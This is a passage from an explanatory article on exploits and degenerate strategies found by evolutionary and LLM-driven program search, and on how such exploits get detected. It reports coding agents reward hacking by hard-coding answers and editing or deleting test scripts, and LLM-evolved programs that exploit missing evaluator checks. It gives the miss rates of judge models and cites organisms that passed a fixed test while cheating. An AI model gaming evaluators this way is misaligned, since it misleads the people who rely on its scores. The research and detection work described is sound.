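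These figures ignore mutation and crossover, which can destroy an exploit as well as create one. OpenEvolve's archive should also slow a takeover, because a new program can replace only the one in its own slot. But the prompt includes other programs besides the parent, so the language model could copy an exploit from one of them into the child of a parent that lacked it.

In the worst scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received its score. That share is far below the 99 percent in the calculation, but the calculation covers only the current population, while the candidates include programs from every stage of the run. The top 69 are a better guide to what happens next, because a search that prefers high-scoring parents would mostly choose from them.

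In three scheduling runs, every program in the upper part of the archive was an exploit. Oved and colleagues dropped these runs because they couldn't credit them with a valid program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that further search becomes effectively meaningless once a single exploit dominates the selection of parents. Its system therefore uses a second agent to flag exploits and bars the flagged programs from becoming parents.

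### What remained of the advantage of evolution

Of the 120 scheduling runs, 3 ended with the exploit as their best program. Even this low rate matters when a researcher repeats a search 40 times and keeps the best result. If each run independently has a 2.5 percent chance of ending with the exploit, the chance that at least one of the 40 does is $1-0.975^{40}$, or about 64 percent. The researcher would then keep the exploit as the result of the whole experiment.

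The best schedule from the search method AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as much as independent sampling, but the ratio fell to 1.02 when Oved and colleagues counted only programs that placed every transaction. For OpenEvolve, the ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX, whose winning programs were all valid, stayed at 1.04. Together with the correction for false prices in Cloudcast, these changes reduce evolution's average advantage across all 15 combinations of task and method from about 35 percent to 7 percent. Almost all of the reduction comes from correcting AdaEvolve's ratio.

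Oved and colleagues corrected a second bias. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent and other programs, so each evolved program uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of tokens, instead of equal numbers of programs, reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9 to 7 percent. After both corrections, evolution led by 5 percent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations, and sampling was slightly ahead in one other.

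These results don't show that evolutionary search has little value in general. Its scores were still rising at the end of the comparison, while those from sampling had nearly levelled off. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage was 30 percent after the same audit. None of the winning schedules in that experiment was an exploit, although three Cloudcast winners reported incorrect prices.

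The three large advantages that survived in the GPT-5 mini runs, between 23 and 28 percent, were all on the Heilbronn problem. The aim is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three points is as large as possible. Its evaluator rejects any answer with a point outside the triangle. The evaluator for the fifth task, packing circles into a square, also checks the output. Oved and colleagues used these two tasks as controls.

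| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs in which the best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | False prices | 2 of 113 |
| Prism | 2 percent of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No invalid output | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | No invalid output | 0 of 120 |

Prism, which involves serving language models on a limited set of GPUs, had by far the highest rate of degenerate programs. Its logs recorded how many requests each program served, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the degenerate programs before comparing scores. Without this filter, the highest-scoring program from each of the three search methods would have been degenerate.

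The same engine, language model and search methods produced no degenerate winner in the 240 runs on the control tasks. This is good evidence that the exploits depended on the missing checks, but the comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ in other ways. For example, a list of points is much easier to verify than a network plan. Running the circle-packing task with its check removed would be a more direct test.

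### Full rewrites and limited edits

Cheng and colleagues observed that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite the whole file than when it could only make limited edits. On Prism, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. On Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds paths through the network, but with full rewrites it left some of the data out of the broadcast, which cut the cost by 90 percent.

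Cheng and colleagues support this comparison with examples but don't report how many exploits each kind of edit produced, so the size of the difference is unknown. They recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. Limiting edits can also rule out good programs with a different structure.

The cache experiments show that limiting what the language model may edit does not by itself prevent exploits. The first two exploits each removed five characters from the selection function, which the model was allowed to change. Poudel and colleagues later restricted the editable region to the scoring formula, leaving the selection function outside it. They then ran the search for 1,500 rounds, requiring policies to discard 83 percent of the cache. By round 1,073 the search had found a valid program that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of their best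 policy. By round 1,264 another program had removed the same five characters from the selection function and scored 95.6, and the search did not retain the valid program.

This happened because the boundary existed only as comments in the file. OpenEvolve applied edits wherever the matching text appeared, and its default prompt to the language model didn't include a warning that part of the file was off limits. Cheng and colleagues reason that restricting edits to one region would have protected the memory limit in Prism, because the limit could be placed outside that region. This works only if the engine rejects edits outside the region.

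## Why degenerate strategies are hard to detect

Preventing a program from changing its memory limit blocks only an exploit that somebody has already noticed. A new exploit usually first appears as a good score, so a designer can mistake it for success.

### A good score from a bad strategy

When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program received the same perfect score as a correct one.

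When exploits are more common than real breakthroughs, a very high score is more likely to come from an exploit. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. One mathematician reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

Rerunning a degenerate strategy won't expose it if the evaluator makes the same error every time. Suppose each measured score is the strategy's true value plus a fixed evaluator error $b$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ runs reduces the noise's standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred runs cut it by a factor of ten, but the average is still off by $b$.

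*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited verifiers that checked a condition on a whole function, such as positivity, only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ is zero at all of these points and negative everywhere between them. Apart from rounding errors, it passes however often the verifier repeats the test.

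Repeating a test can expose an exploit that depends on a lasting change to the environment. In another GenProg experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One program deleted the files, and the test function then gave it and all its peers perfect scores. If the experimenters had restored the files and rerun the peers on their own, the peers' scores would have dropped sharply. But the program that deleted the files would presumably have deleted them again and kept its perfect score.

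### Reading an evolved strategy

Degenerate strategies are hard to detect by inspection because evolved designs can be very hard to follow. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that, after 5,000 generations, could perfectly tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. When Thompson disabled the elements that weren't connected to the main circuit, assuming they did nothing, performance got worse. The circuit relied on subtle electromagnetic coupling between its parts. It also worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on peculiarities of that chip, neither of which a circuit diagram would have shown.

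Programs written by language models look more readable, but a search can produce tens of thousands of them, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve mostly judged a run by its score chart, the mathematical objects the programs produced and pictures of those objects. Reading only the comments in the code is quicker but unreliable. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, warn that the comments in their evolved programs come from the language model and may be inaccurate.

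Even a readable design doesn't help a reader who doesn't know which constraint is missing. In one project, digital evolution designed a lens system twice as good as two families of solutions that earlier work had identified as likely optimal. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, but the formal specification didn't limit thickness, so all the required measurements were within range.

Experts can often spot a degenerate solution at once when the output is a picture they can recognise as absurd, but this kind of review works less well for a 128-bit table of coffee prices. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock structures from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored the structures by a standard criterion from geology. The high-scoring structures delighted the experimenters until an expert looked at them and saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks.

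### Scores that depend on opponents

In coevolution, a score has no fixed meaning. Kumar and colleagues evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In a battle among $N$ warriors over $T$ time steps, the survivors at each step share $N/T$ points equally. As long as somebody survives, the scores add up to $N$, so the average is 1 whether the warriors are excellent or terrible.

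Scores are also ambiguous in contests without a fixed total. According to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), constant fitness can mean that neither population is improving or that both are improving and cancelling out each other's gains. A rise can be misleading too. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each new champion can beat the one before it while the population only cycles through the same three strategies. Kumar and colleagues found 77 percent fewer such cycles when each new warrior had to compete with up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one.

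To measure absolute progress, a researcher needs opponents that don't change with the population. These can come from earlier generations, as they did for Marks and colleagues' coffee managers, or from a separate evolutionary run. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes a third option, in which Noble and Watson added fixed, hand-written poker strategies.

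Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3 percent of these warriors, at least one specialist won or tied. But the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9 percent of them, so success against its training opponent was a poor guide to its general ability.

Testing an evolved agent against outside opponents reveals a lack of general skill, but not necessarily an exploit. In a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded their representation of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed. Testing this player against new opponents with the same weakness would have made it look even stronger.

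### A missed exploit and a false alarm

A deliberate test can also miss an exploit. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, cope with a high mutation rate, separately from improvements in replication speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then started to rise.

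Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time.

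An organism that performs such a task half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing the test. If it then replicates 10 percent faster per generation, and no new mutation triggers another test, its lineage makes up for the risk of failing within eight generations. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

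Mutants that replicated quickly in the test died, so the only fast replicators left were those whose speed the test failed to measure. This could happen without any organism knowing that it was in a test. Any detector that decides which candidates survive will select for undetected exploits in the same way.

Babak Hodjat's team nearly made the opposite mistake. They were testing a distributed computing platform called EC-Star on the multiplexer problem, and the evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules. In a multiplexer, some input lines form an address that determines which of the other lines to pass on. With three address lines and eight data lines, there are only $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible inputs, so the team tested a suspicious solution on all of them and found that it was correct.

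If they had simply discarded solutions that looked too small, they would have lost a valid one. (The test cleared it only for that logic engine, however, and it might fail in one that evaluated the rules in a different order.)

In another experiment, suspiciously simple solutions did turn out to be exploits. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-performing networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They could succeed by reversing whatever had worked last time, because the experiment always alternated food and poison. Presenting the objects in random order fixed the problem. A suspiciously simple solution is therefore worth testing, but its simplicity alone doesn't justify rejecting it.

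### Detection methods tested on coding agents

Researchers have published error rates for some detection methods, mostly for individual coding agents rather than evolved populations. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, some test cases and the testing script. It could therefore copy the expected answers into its program or change the tests instead of solving the problem.

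Gabor and colleagues used three automatic detection methods. They held back 30 percent of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. They also detected any change to the test files, and had a language model judge the final code. A person then reviewed 27 solutions, most of which an automatic method had flagged. The main comparison covered OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

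| Method | False alarms | Known misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 4 of 14 flagged solutions were honest attempts | 3 shortcuts by Claude Code passed every test |
| Changes to test files | 5 or 6 harmless deletions | Any hard-coded answer |
| GPT-5 as judge | 3 of 296 solutions without reward hacking | 2 of 12 reward hacks |

Some genuine attempts failed the held-out tests because they were too slow or mishandled a rare case. The programs that wrongly passed used shortcuts that happened to work on every available test, including the held-out ones. Gabor and colleagues class these shortcuts as misaligned behaviour, not as reward hacking in the strict sense. Checking only the programs that pass the visible tests would also miss some hard-coding. Claude Code hard-coded answers on three problems with sound tests, but covered so few cases that at least two of these programs failed the visible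 tests.

Detecting changes to files was of limited use in the main comparison because it flagged only correct solutions. Gemini CLI deleted the testing script several times, apparently to clean up after its correct program had passed. It also edited the script once, which Gabor and colleagues count as reward hacking, although its program was correct in that case too.

The judge did best, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 16.7 percent. But the miss rate is based on only 12 cases, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 48 percent. The reviewers also only spot-checked solutions that no method had flagged, so they would usually count an exploit that every method missed as honest. Gabor and colleagues also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found the same miss rate and a higher false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent on more complex tasks.

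Language models are much worse at detecting reward hacking when the material is harder. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested them on 517 long coding sessions, 249 of them honest. A language model generated the sessions, with instructions to make the reward hacking subtle, and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45 percent on single sessions and 63 percent when it could compare several. These figures are macro F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, not the share of hacks found. On the full set, a judge that called every session honest would score about 33 percent.

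The models were fairly good at identifying mechanical tricks, such as altered tests, but poor at identifying tricks that required understanding what the user wanted. They often excused a session because the user had accepted the result. Spotting a violation of an omitted constraint usually requires understanding what the user wanted, because nothing in the code marks the violation.

Comparison with other sessions also helped the models more when most of those sessions were honest. It would therefore help less in an evolving population once an exploit has taken over, because most of the programs available for comparison would use it.

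### Detection during an evolutionary search

A judge's error rate per program also matters more when a search generates thousands of programs. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a judge that screens 10,000 legitimate programs rejects about 100. Missed exploits matter more than false alarms because selection copies them. If the search produces ten different exploits and the judge independently misses each with probability 1/6, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-(5/6)^{10}$, or about 84 percent. The descendants of a program that gets through will probably get through too, because they use the same exploit.

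*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads each candidate's code after the evaluator has scored it. Vesper had to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible.

Vesper flagged 7.8 percent of candidates when OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini checked them. The share rose to 16.6 percent when the writing agents could consult a database of earlier attempts, and it was zero when the cheaper model both wrote and checked the programs. The paper concludes that more capable models produce more exploits, but that conclusion is based on two models, one task and two runs per condition.

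Without the second agent, the highest score with GPT-5.2-Codex exceeded 10 billion. No valid answer can come anywhere near that. The circles' areas can add up to at most 1, so for radii $r_1, \dots, r_{26}$,

$$\Big(\sum r_i\Big)^2 \le 26 \sum r_i^2 \le \frac{26}{\pi},$$

which limits the sum of the radii to about 2.88. For runs without detection, the researchers simply excluded scores above 3. The best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the best score with detection. So the second agent kept absurd scores out of the search, but the results don't show that it led to better packings.

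The paper doesn't report the second agent's error rates, so the flagged share of 7.8 percent could include false alarms and leave out exploits. The cheaper model's flagged share of zero is more convincing, because its runs without detection also produced no impossible scores.

AlphaEvolve's interface is designed to catch exploits before the search begins. The user runs the evaluation function in a small test, and a "critique agent" scans the setup for patterns that the developers have seen lead to reward hacking. Bäuerle and colleagues call this effective for common patterns, but don't report how many flaws it found or missed. They acknowledge having limited evidence that many of their tools are effective.

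AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but exploits still emerged often during the runs. In one case, a program defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. It would be difficult to anticipate every such trick.

### Checks that don't require knowing the exploit

A designer can still look for signs common to many exploits. The easiest check is to record outcomes that don't count towards the score. For the coffee managers, these could include market share, the retailer's profit and the amount of coffee sold per household.

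The length of the search can also be a clue. When Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved a controller for a robot arm in a modified simulator, the search took five times as long as before. Watching the arm, they found that its main motor was disabled. The arm was turning by swinging its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back. It still reached its targets, so success alone would not have revealed the fault.

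Measures used to detect degenerate strategies should stay out of the score, because selection would otherwise act on them too. They miss any quantity that nobody thinks to record, and they can repeat the original error. For example, a second cost report for Cloudcast would look just as good if it used the same false prices.

A designer can count how often an agent takes each action without first guessing what might be wrong. The Folgers agent that discounted in most weeks stands out against the human managers, and a walking creature that never uses its muscles stands out even more. But totals can hide when actions happen. The seven-week loophole covered only 14 percent of each game, so a designer would have had to count the early weeks separately to find it. An action count in the test environment would also have missed the problem with Ofria's organisms, because they behaved differently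 there.

Omitted constraints often push a strategy to an extreme, so values at their limits are worth checking. The designer can move the limit and run the search again. In the pricing example, a seller selected on margin raises its price from $5 to $10 when the cap rises to $10, while a seller selected on profit stays at $2. This shows whether the objective or the cap determines the price. A price that follows the cap isn't proof of an exploit, since the best legitimate answer may also lie at a limit. The check misses strategies that exploit a threshold in the middle of the range, as the Maxwell House agent may have done by advertising at $2.33. It also misses quantities for which nobody set a limit, such as the thickness of a lens.

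Sudden rises in score have exposed several exploits. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, and scored them by how high the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. Some creatures scored nearly ten times higher than earlier ones. When he watched them, he saw tall poles with heavy tops that kicked off and somersaulted, which swung the bottom block high into the air without a jump. In the GenProg experiment with the deleted files, many perfect scores also appeared at once.

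An exploit may be present from the start. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for braking aircraft on a carrier deck and almost immediately got nearly perfect results. The controllers applied forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and rolled over to zero, which made the landings seem gentle. Feldt became suspicious because he had expected the problem to be hard. A designer without that expectation might have taken the run for a success.

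An exploit can also develop gradually. Sims's creatures, for example, could get a little taller each generation. Other exploits produce low scores. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning whose rewards quickly levelled off at a very low value. The models were shuffling the sample submission for a task and handing it in. An alarm for unusually high scores would have missed this.

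The most demanding check is to run the best strategies in a second environment that someone else has built from different data or code. A large drop in score suggests that the strategy depends on a peculiarity of the first environment, but the second might also be stricter for an unrelated reason. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) therefore confirms a reward hack only if a program passes a lenient evaluator, fails a strict one and contains one of three known tricks. A designer who doesn't yet know the trick can't apply the last condition, so a disagreement between environments is only a reason to inspect the strategy.

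Testing in a second environment also fails to expose a degenerate strategy when both environments leave out the same constraint. If both coffee simulators had left out the supermarket's rules, both would have rewarded endless discounts. When the flaw is in the score, even a perfect second environment doesn't help. Sims's towers would fall over in any accurate physics simulator, so they would score well for speed in a second one too.

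## What a degenerate strategy reveals about the environment model

A strategy that scores well only because of an error in the environment model can help the designer find that error. Every environment model is inexact, so it will overestimate some strategies and underestimate others. Selection on the model's scores favours the overestimated ones, so the winner of a long search is a good place to look for errors in the model.

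### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines this effect in business decisions. It shows that the option with the highest estimated value is worth less than estimated, on average, even if the estimates are unbiased (meaning that the errors for any single option average out to zero).

Suppose three strategies are all worth zero, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The designer picks the strategy with the highest estimate. The highest of three such errors is 0.85 on average, so the designer overestimates the value of the chosen strategy by an average of 0.85.

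The disappointment is smaller if the strategies' true values differ, because the designer is then more likely to pick the best one. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the designer picks the best strategy 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the original paper, which had reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at one standard deviation because of an error in its simulation.

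An evolutionary search compares far more than three strategies. If every strategy's true value is zero, the highest estimate averages about 1.5 for 10 strategies, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

The effect is worse when the model is more accurate for some strategies than for others. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the model's errors are also normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A strategy with score $s$ then has an expected true value of

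$$\frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Now suppose a run produces 1,000 strategies, of which 900 resemble the data used to fit the model and 100 are unlike anything in it. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar strategies and 3 for the unfamiliar ones. The best-scoring familiar strategy scores about 3.6 and is worth about 2.9. The best-scoring unfamiliar one scores about 7.9 but is worth only 0.8, so a designer who trusts the scores picks it.

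Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls less reliable estimates more strongly towards the average. Here it divides the first score by 1.25 and the second by 10, so the familiar strategy scores higher. But if the errors had the same standard deviation for every strategy, the correction would remove the disappointment without changing the ranking. It also requires an estimate of the model's accuracy for each strategy, which is hardest to get for strategies that nobody has tried.

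Evolution makes this problem worse because the model usually makes a similar error when evaluating a strategy's offspring. Later generations therefore cluster around the strategies whose performance the model overestimates most.

### Two sellers whose customers can't leave

In the earlier pricing example, each of 1,000 buyers had to buy from one of two sellers. This requirement did no harm while the rival's price stayed at $2, because a seller that charged too much lost its customers to the rival. But if both sellers raise their prices together, each keeps 500 buyers at any price $p$ and earns $500(p-1)$ dollars. Every extra dollar in price adds $500 to each seller's profit, so there is no finite best price.

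Real buyers can go without. Suppose that not buying is worth as much to them as buying at $3. In the formula behind the example, an option's share is its weight divided by the total weight of all options. A seller that charges $p$ has weight $e^{-2p}$, and not buying now has weight $e^{-6}$. If both sellers charge the same price, each one's share of the 1,000 potential buyers is

$$s(p) = \frac{e^{-2p}}{2e^{-2p}+e^{-6}} = \frac{1}{2+e^{2(p-3)}}.$$

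Each seller's profit is $1000\,(p-1)\,s(p)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $(2p-3)\,e^{2(p-3)} = 2$, and the solution is a price of about $2.85. Each seller then has 365 customers and earns about $675, while 270 people buy nothing.

| Price charged by both | Profit each, if everyone must buy | Customers each, if buyers can leave | Profit each, if buyers can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $500 | 468 | $468 |
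| $2.50 | $750 | 422 | $633 |
| $2.85 | $925 | 365 | $675 |
| $3.00 | $1,000 | 333 | $667 |
| $4.00 | $1,500 | 107 | $320 |
| $5.00 | $2,000 | 18 | $71 |

If both sellers use the same evolved price, just as the two sellers in Tian's experiment shared one prompt, selection on profit pushes that price to the simulation's cap. With a cap of $5, each seller earns $2,000 in the simulation but would earn only $71 if buyers could leave.

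A seller selected on margin also ends at the cap, but for a different reason. Its objective is wrong, and raising the price lowers profit even according to the simulation. Here the sellers already have the objective they want, and the simulation predicts that profit will rise forever. A price stuck at the cap under a profit score therefore suggests that something is missing from the demand model, such as buyers who give up or shop elsewhere. (The coffee simulation similarly left out a limit on demand and the shopper's option of going to another supermarket.)

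The omission is hard to notice if the sellers evolve separately and each seeks only its own profit. Neither gains by raising its price alone, so they settle at $2. If the model includes the buyers' option not to buy, the sellers settle at about $1.95.

Sales data may not reveal the omission either. Adding the option not to buy reduces both sellers' sales by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their market shares. Both models therefore fit market-share data equally well at every pair of prices. Only data on total sales could distinguish them, and when both sellers charge $2, the totals differ by 6 percent.

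### Errors in a simulator's arithmetic

A simulator can also contain the right laws but calculate them badly under untested conditions. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims first used Euler's method to simulate the swimming creatures he evolved. The method advances motion in short steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

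A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows why an agent benefits from moving fast. The weight's energy should stay constant, but each Euler step of length $h$ multiplies it by $1+\omega^2h^2$, where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the energy grows by about 4 percent every second if the weight bounces once a second, and by a factor of about 50 every second if it bounces ten times a second.

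In a later project on soft robots, the size of the error depended on the creatures' bodies, because the simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this with an upward force, which made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. In response, the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at ground contact and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

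Fixing one error in a model may only lead the search to another. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by an energy model that the physicists had checked thoroughly. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists changed the model to prevent this, the search found another arrangement with very low energy, which violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Their model may have been accurate for the arrangements that physicists normally study, but nothing restricted the search to those.

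Similarly, Feldt's aircraft controllers seemed to land planes gently because the simulator's numbers overflowed. Computers often store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. With 16 bits, for example, the largest value can be 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0. When an enormous force rolled over to zero, the controller scored well, as if it had put no stress on the cable, the plane's hook or the pilot.

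A designer could have caught this without knowing anything about overflow. Lehman and colleagues place the system on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, describes it as one for runways and lists its limits. It had to stop aircraft with up to 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy within 335 metres. Energy is force times distance, so the braking force on such an aircraft must average at least

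$$\frac{88.1 \times 10^6}{335} \approx 263{,}000 \text{ newtons},$$

if we ignore air resistance. Any simulated landing that stops the plane in time with less force than this contains an error, whatever its cause.

### An evolved agent in a learned copy of Doom

Programmers wrote those simulators by hand. A designer can instead train a neural network to imitate an environment and evolve agents inside the imitation. Ha and Schmidhuber did this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), using a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across the room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the scenario counts as solved if the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

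The experiment began with a program recording 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each video frame into a short list of numbers, and a second learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then evolved a controller with only 1,088 adjustable weights, using only the second network's predictions instead of the real game. Finally, the researchers ran the controller in the real game.

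In early runs, the agents found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball did start to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Nothing like this works in the real game. The controller could exploit more than the pictures on the screen because it could also read the predictive network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's memory.

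The predictive network assigns probabilities to several possible continuations and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The figure after each ± shows the spread across games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
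| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost the maximum in the learned model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same experiment, the monsters at this setting never shot, no matter what the agent did, because the network never produced the less likely continuations in which fireballs appear. Nearly every controller would therefore have scored close to the maximum without finding any trick, so selection had almost no differences in score to act on.

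Raising the temperature made the learned model less predictable, so a trick that depended on one precise sequence of predictions stopped working reliably. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the noisy model. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the agent learned less, although its results were steadier.

Noise is only a partial solution, because the designer still needs the real environment to choose how much to add. Someone who compared only the scores in the learned model would have picked a temperature of 0.10, the worst setting of the five. The table also doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated evolution runs at each temperature.

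Ha and Schmidhuber attribute most failures to the network's training data, which came from random play and so lacked many of the situations that a skilled player reaches. Selection pushed the agent toward the situations that the network predicted worst, as with the unfamiliar strategies in the optimizer's curse example.

The experiment is old, and its predictive network had 1.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A larger network trained on more varied play would presumably make fewer such errors. But the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that scale alone won't remove the problem, since policies are unlikely to rank in exactly the same order in even a large network's simulation as in the real game.

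### Searching for a model's errors on purpose

Evolution can find errors in simulations by accident, but a designer can also use it to look for them. In *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, Miller (1998) proposed using automatic searches to try to "break" a model's implications. The tester chooses a conclusion drawn from the model and scores parameter settings by how badly they undermine it. A search algorithm then looks for the settings with the highest scores.

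Miller demonstrated the method on World3, a simulation of global population, resources and industry from 1900 to 2100. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* notes that nobody could grasp all of World3's interactions by looking at its diagram. Miller's search found small but powerful nonlinear effects that could point to weaknesses in the model.

Changing one parameter at a time can miss such effects. In the pricing model without an option to leave, suppose both sellers start at $2. If only the first seller changes its price, its profit never exceeds $500. If only the rival changes its price, the first seller earns at most $1,000, by winning all 1,000 buyers. Neither result looks wrong. A search that varies both prices together soon finds that each seller earns $4,500 when both charge $10, and that profit keeps growing as both prices rise.

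Testing every combination of parameter values is rarely feasible. In *The Building and Assurance of Agent-Based Models*, Midgley, Marks and Kunchamwar describe a supermarket simulation in which one retailer, five manufacturers and 1,000 consumers each follow their own rules. Testing only three values for each of its 37 parameters would require $3^{37}$, or about $4.5\times10^{17}$, runs. At a thousand runs per second, that would take about 14 million years. They therefore propose using a genetic algorithm, based on Miller's ideas, to search the combinations instead.

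People often confuse verification with validation. Verification means checking that the software correctly implements the model the researcher intended, while validation means checking that the model is accurate enough for its purpose. Feldt's overflow is a failure of verification, because nobody intended an enormous force to count as zero. Leaving out the option not to buy is a failure of validation, because the program would calculate exactly what the formula requires.

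Midgley, Marks and Kunchamwar's own model is more realistic than the old coffee simulation in some ways. Its retailer is an agent with its own profits, which decides which promotions to accept, and only one brand can promote in a given week. But its consumers never forget an advertisement, and its manufacturers can't negotiate. After their experiments with assurance, they recommended building simpler models and testing them from the start. This seems sensible, since each new parameter adds combinations for both the search and the tester to explore.

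Feldt used evolved programs to question the requirements as well. He tested 400 controllers, the best from 25 runs at each of 16 settings, on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. None of them exceeded the limit on cable force, which might mean the design called for a stronger cable than necessary. Many failures involved the force on the plane's hook and clustered near particular masses and speeds, because the specification gave limits only at certain points. Feldt suggested asking the client whether a continuous rule would be better.

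Such conclusions still depend on the simulator, which didn't model oscillations caused by the elasticity of the tape that held the cable. These oscillations could raise the peak force in a real landing, so a designer who ordered a weaker cable based on the 400 controllers could underestimate the force it must withstand. Feldt also warned that evolved programs might fail in different places from programs written by people.

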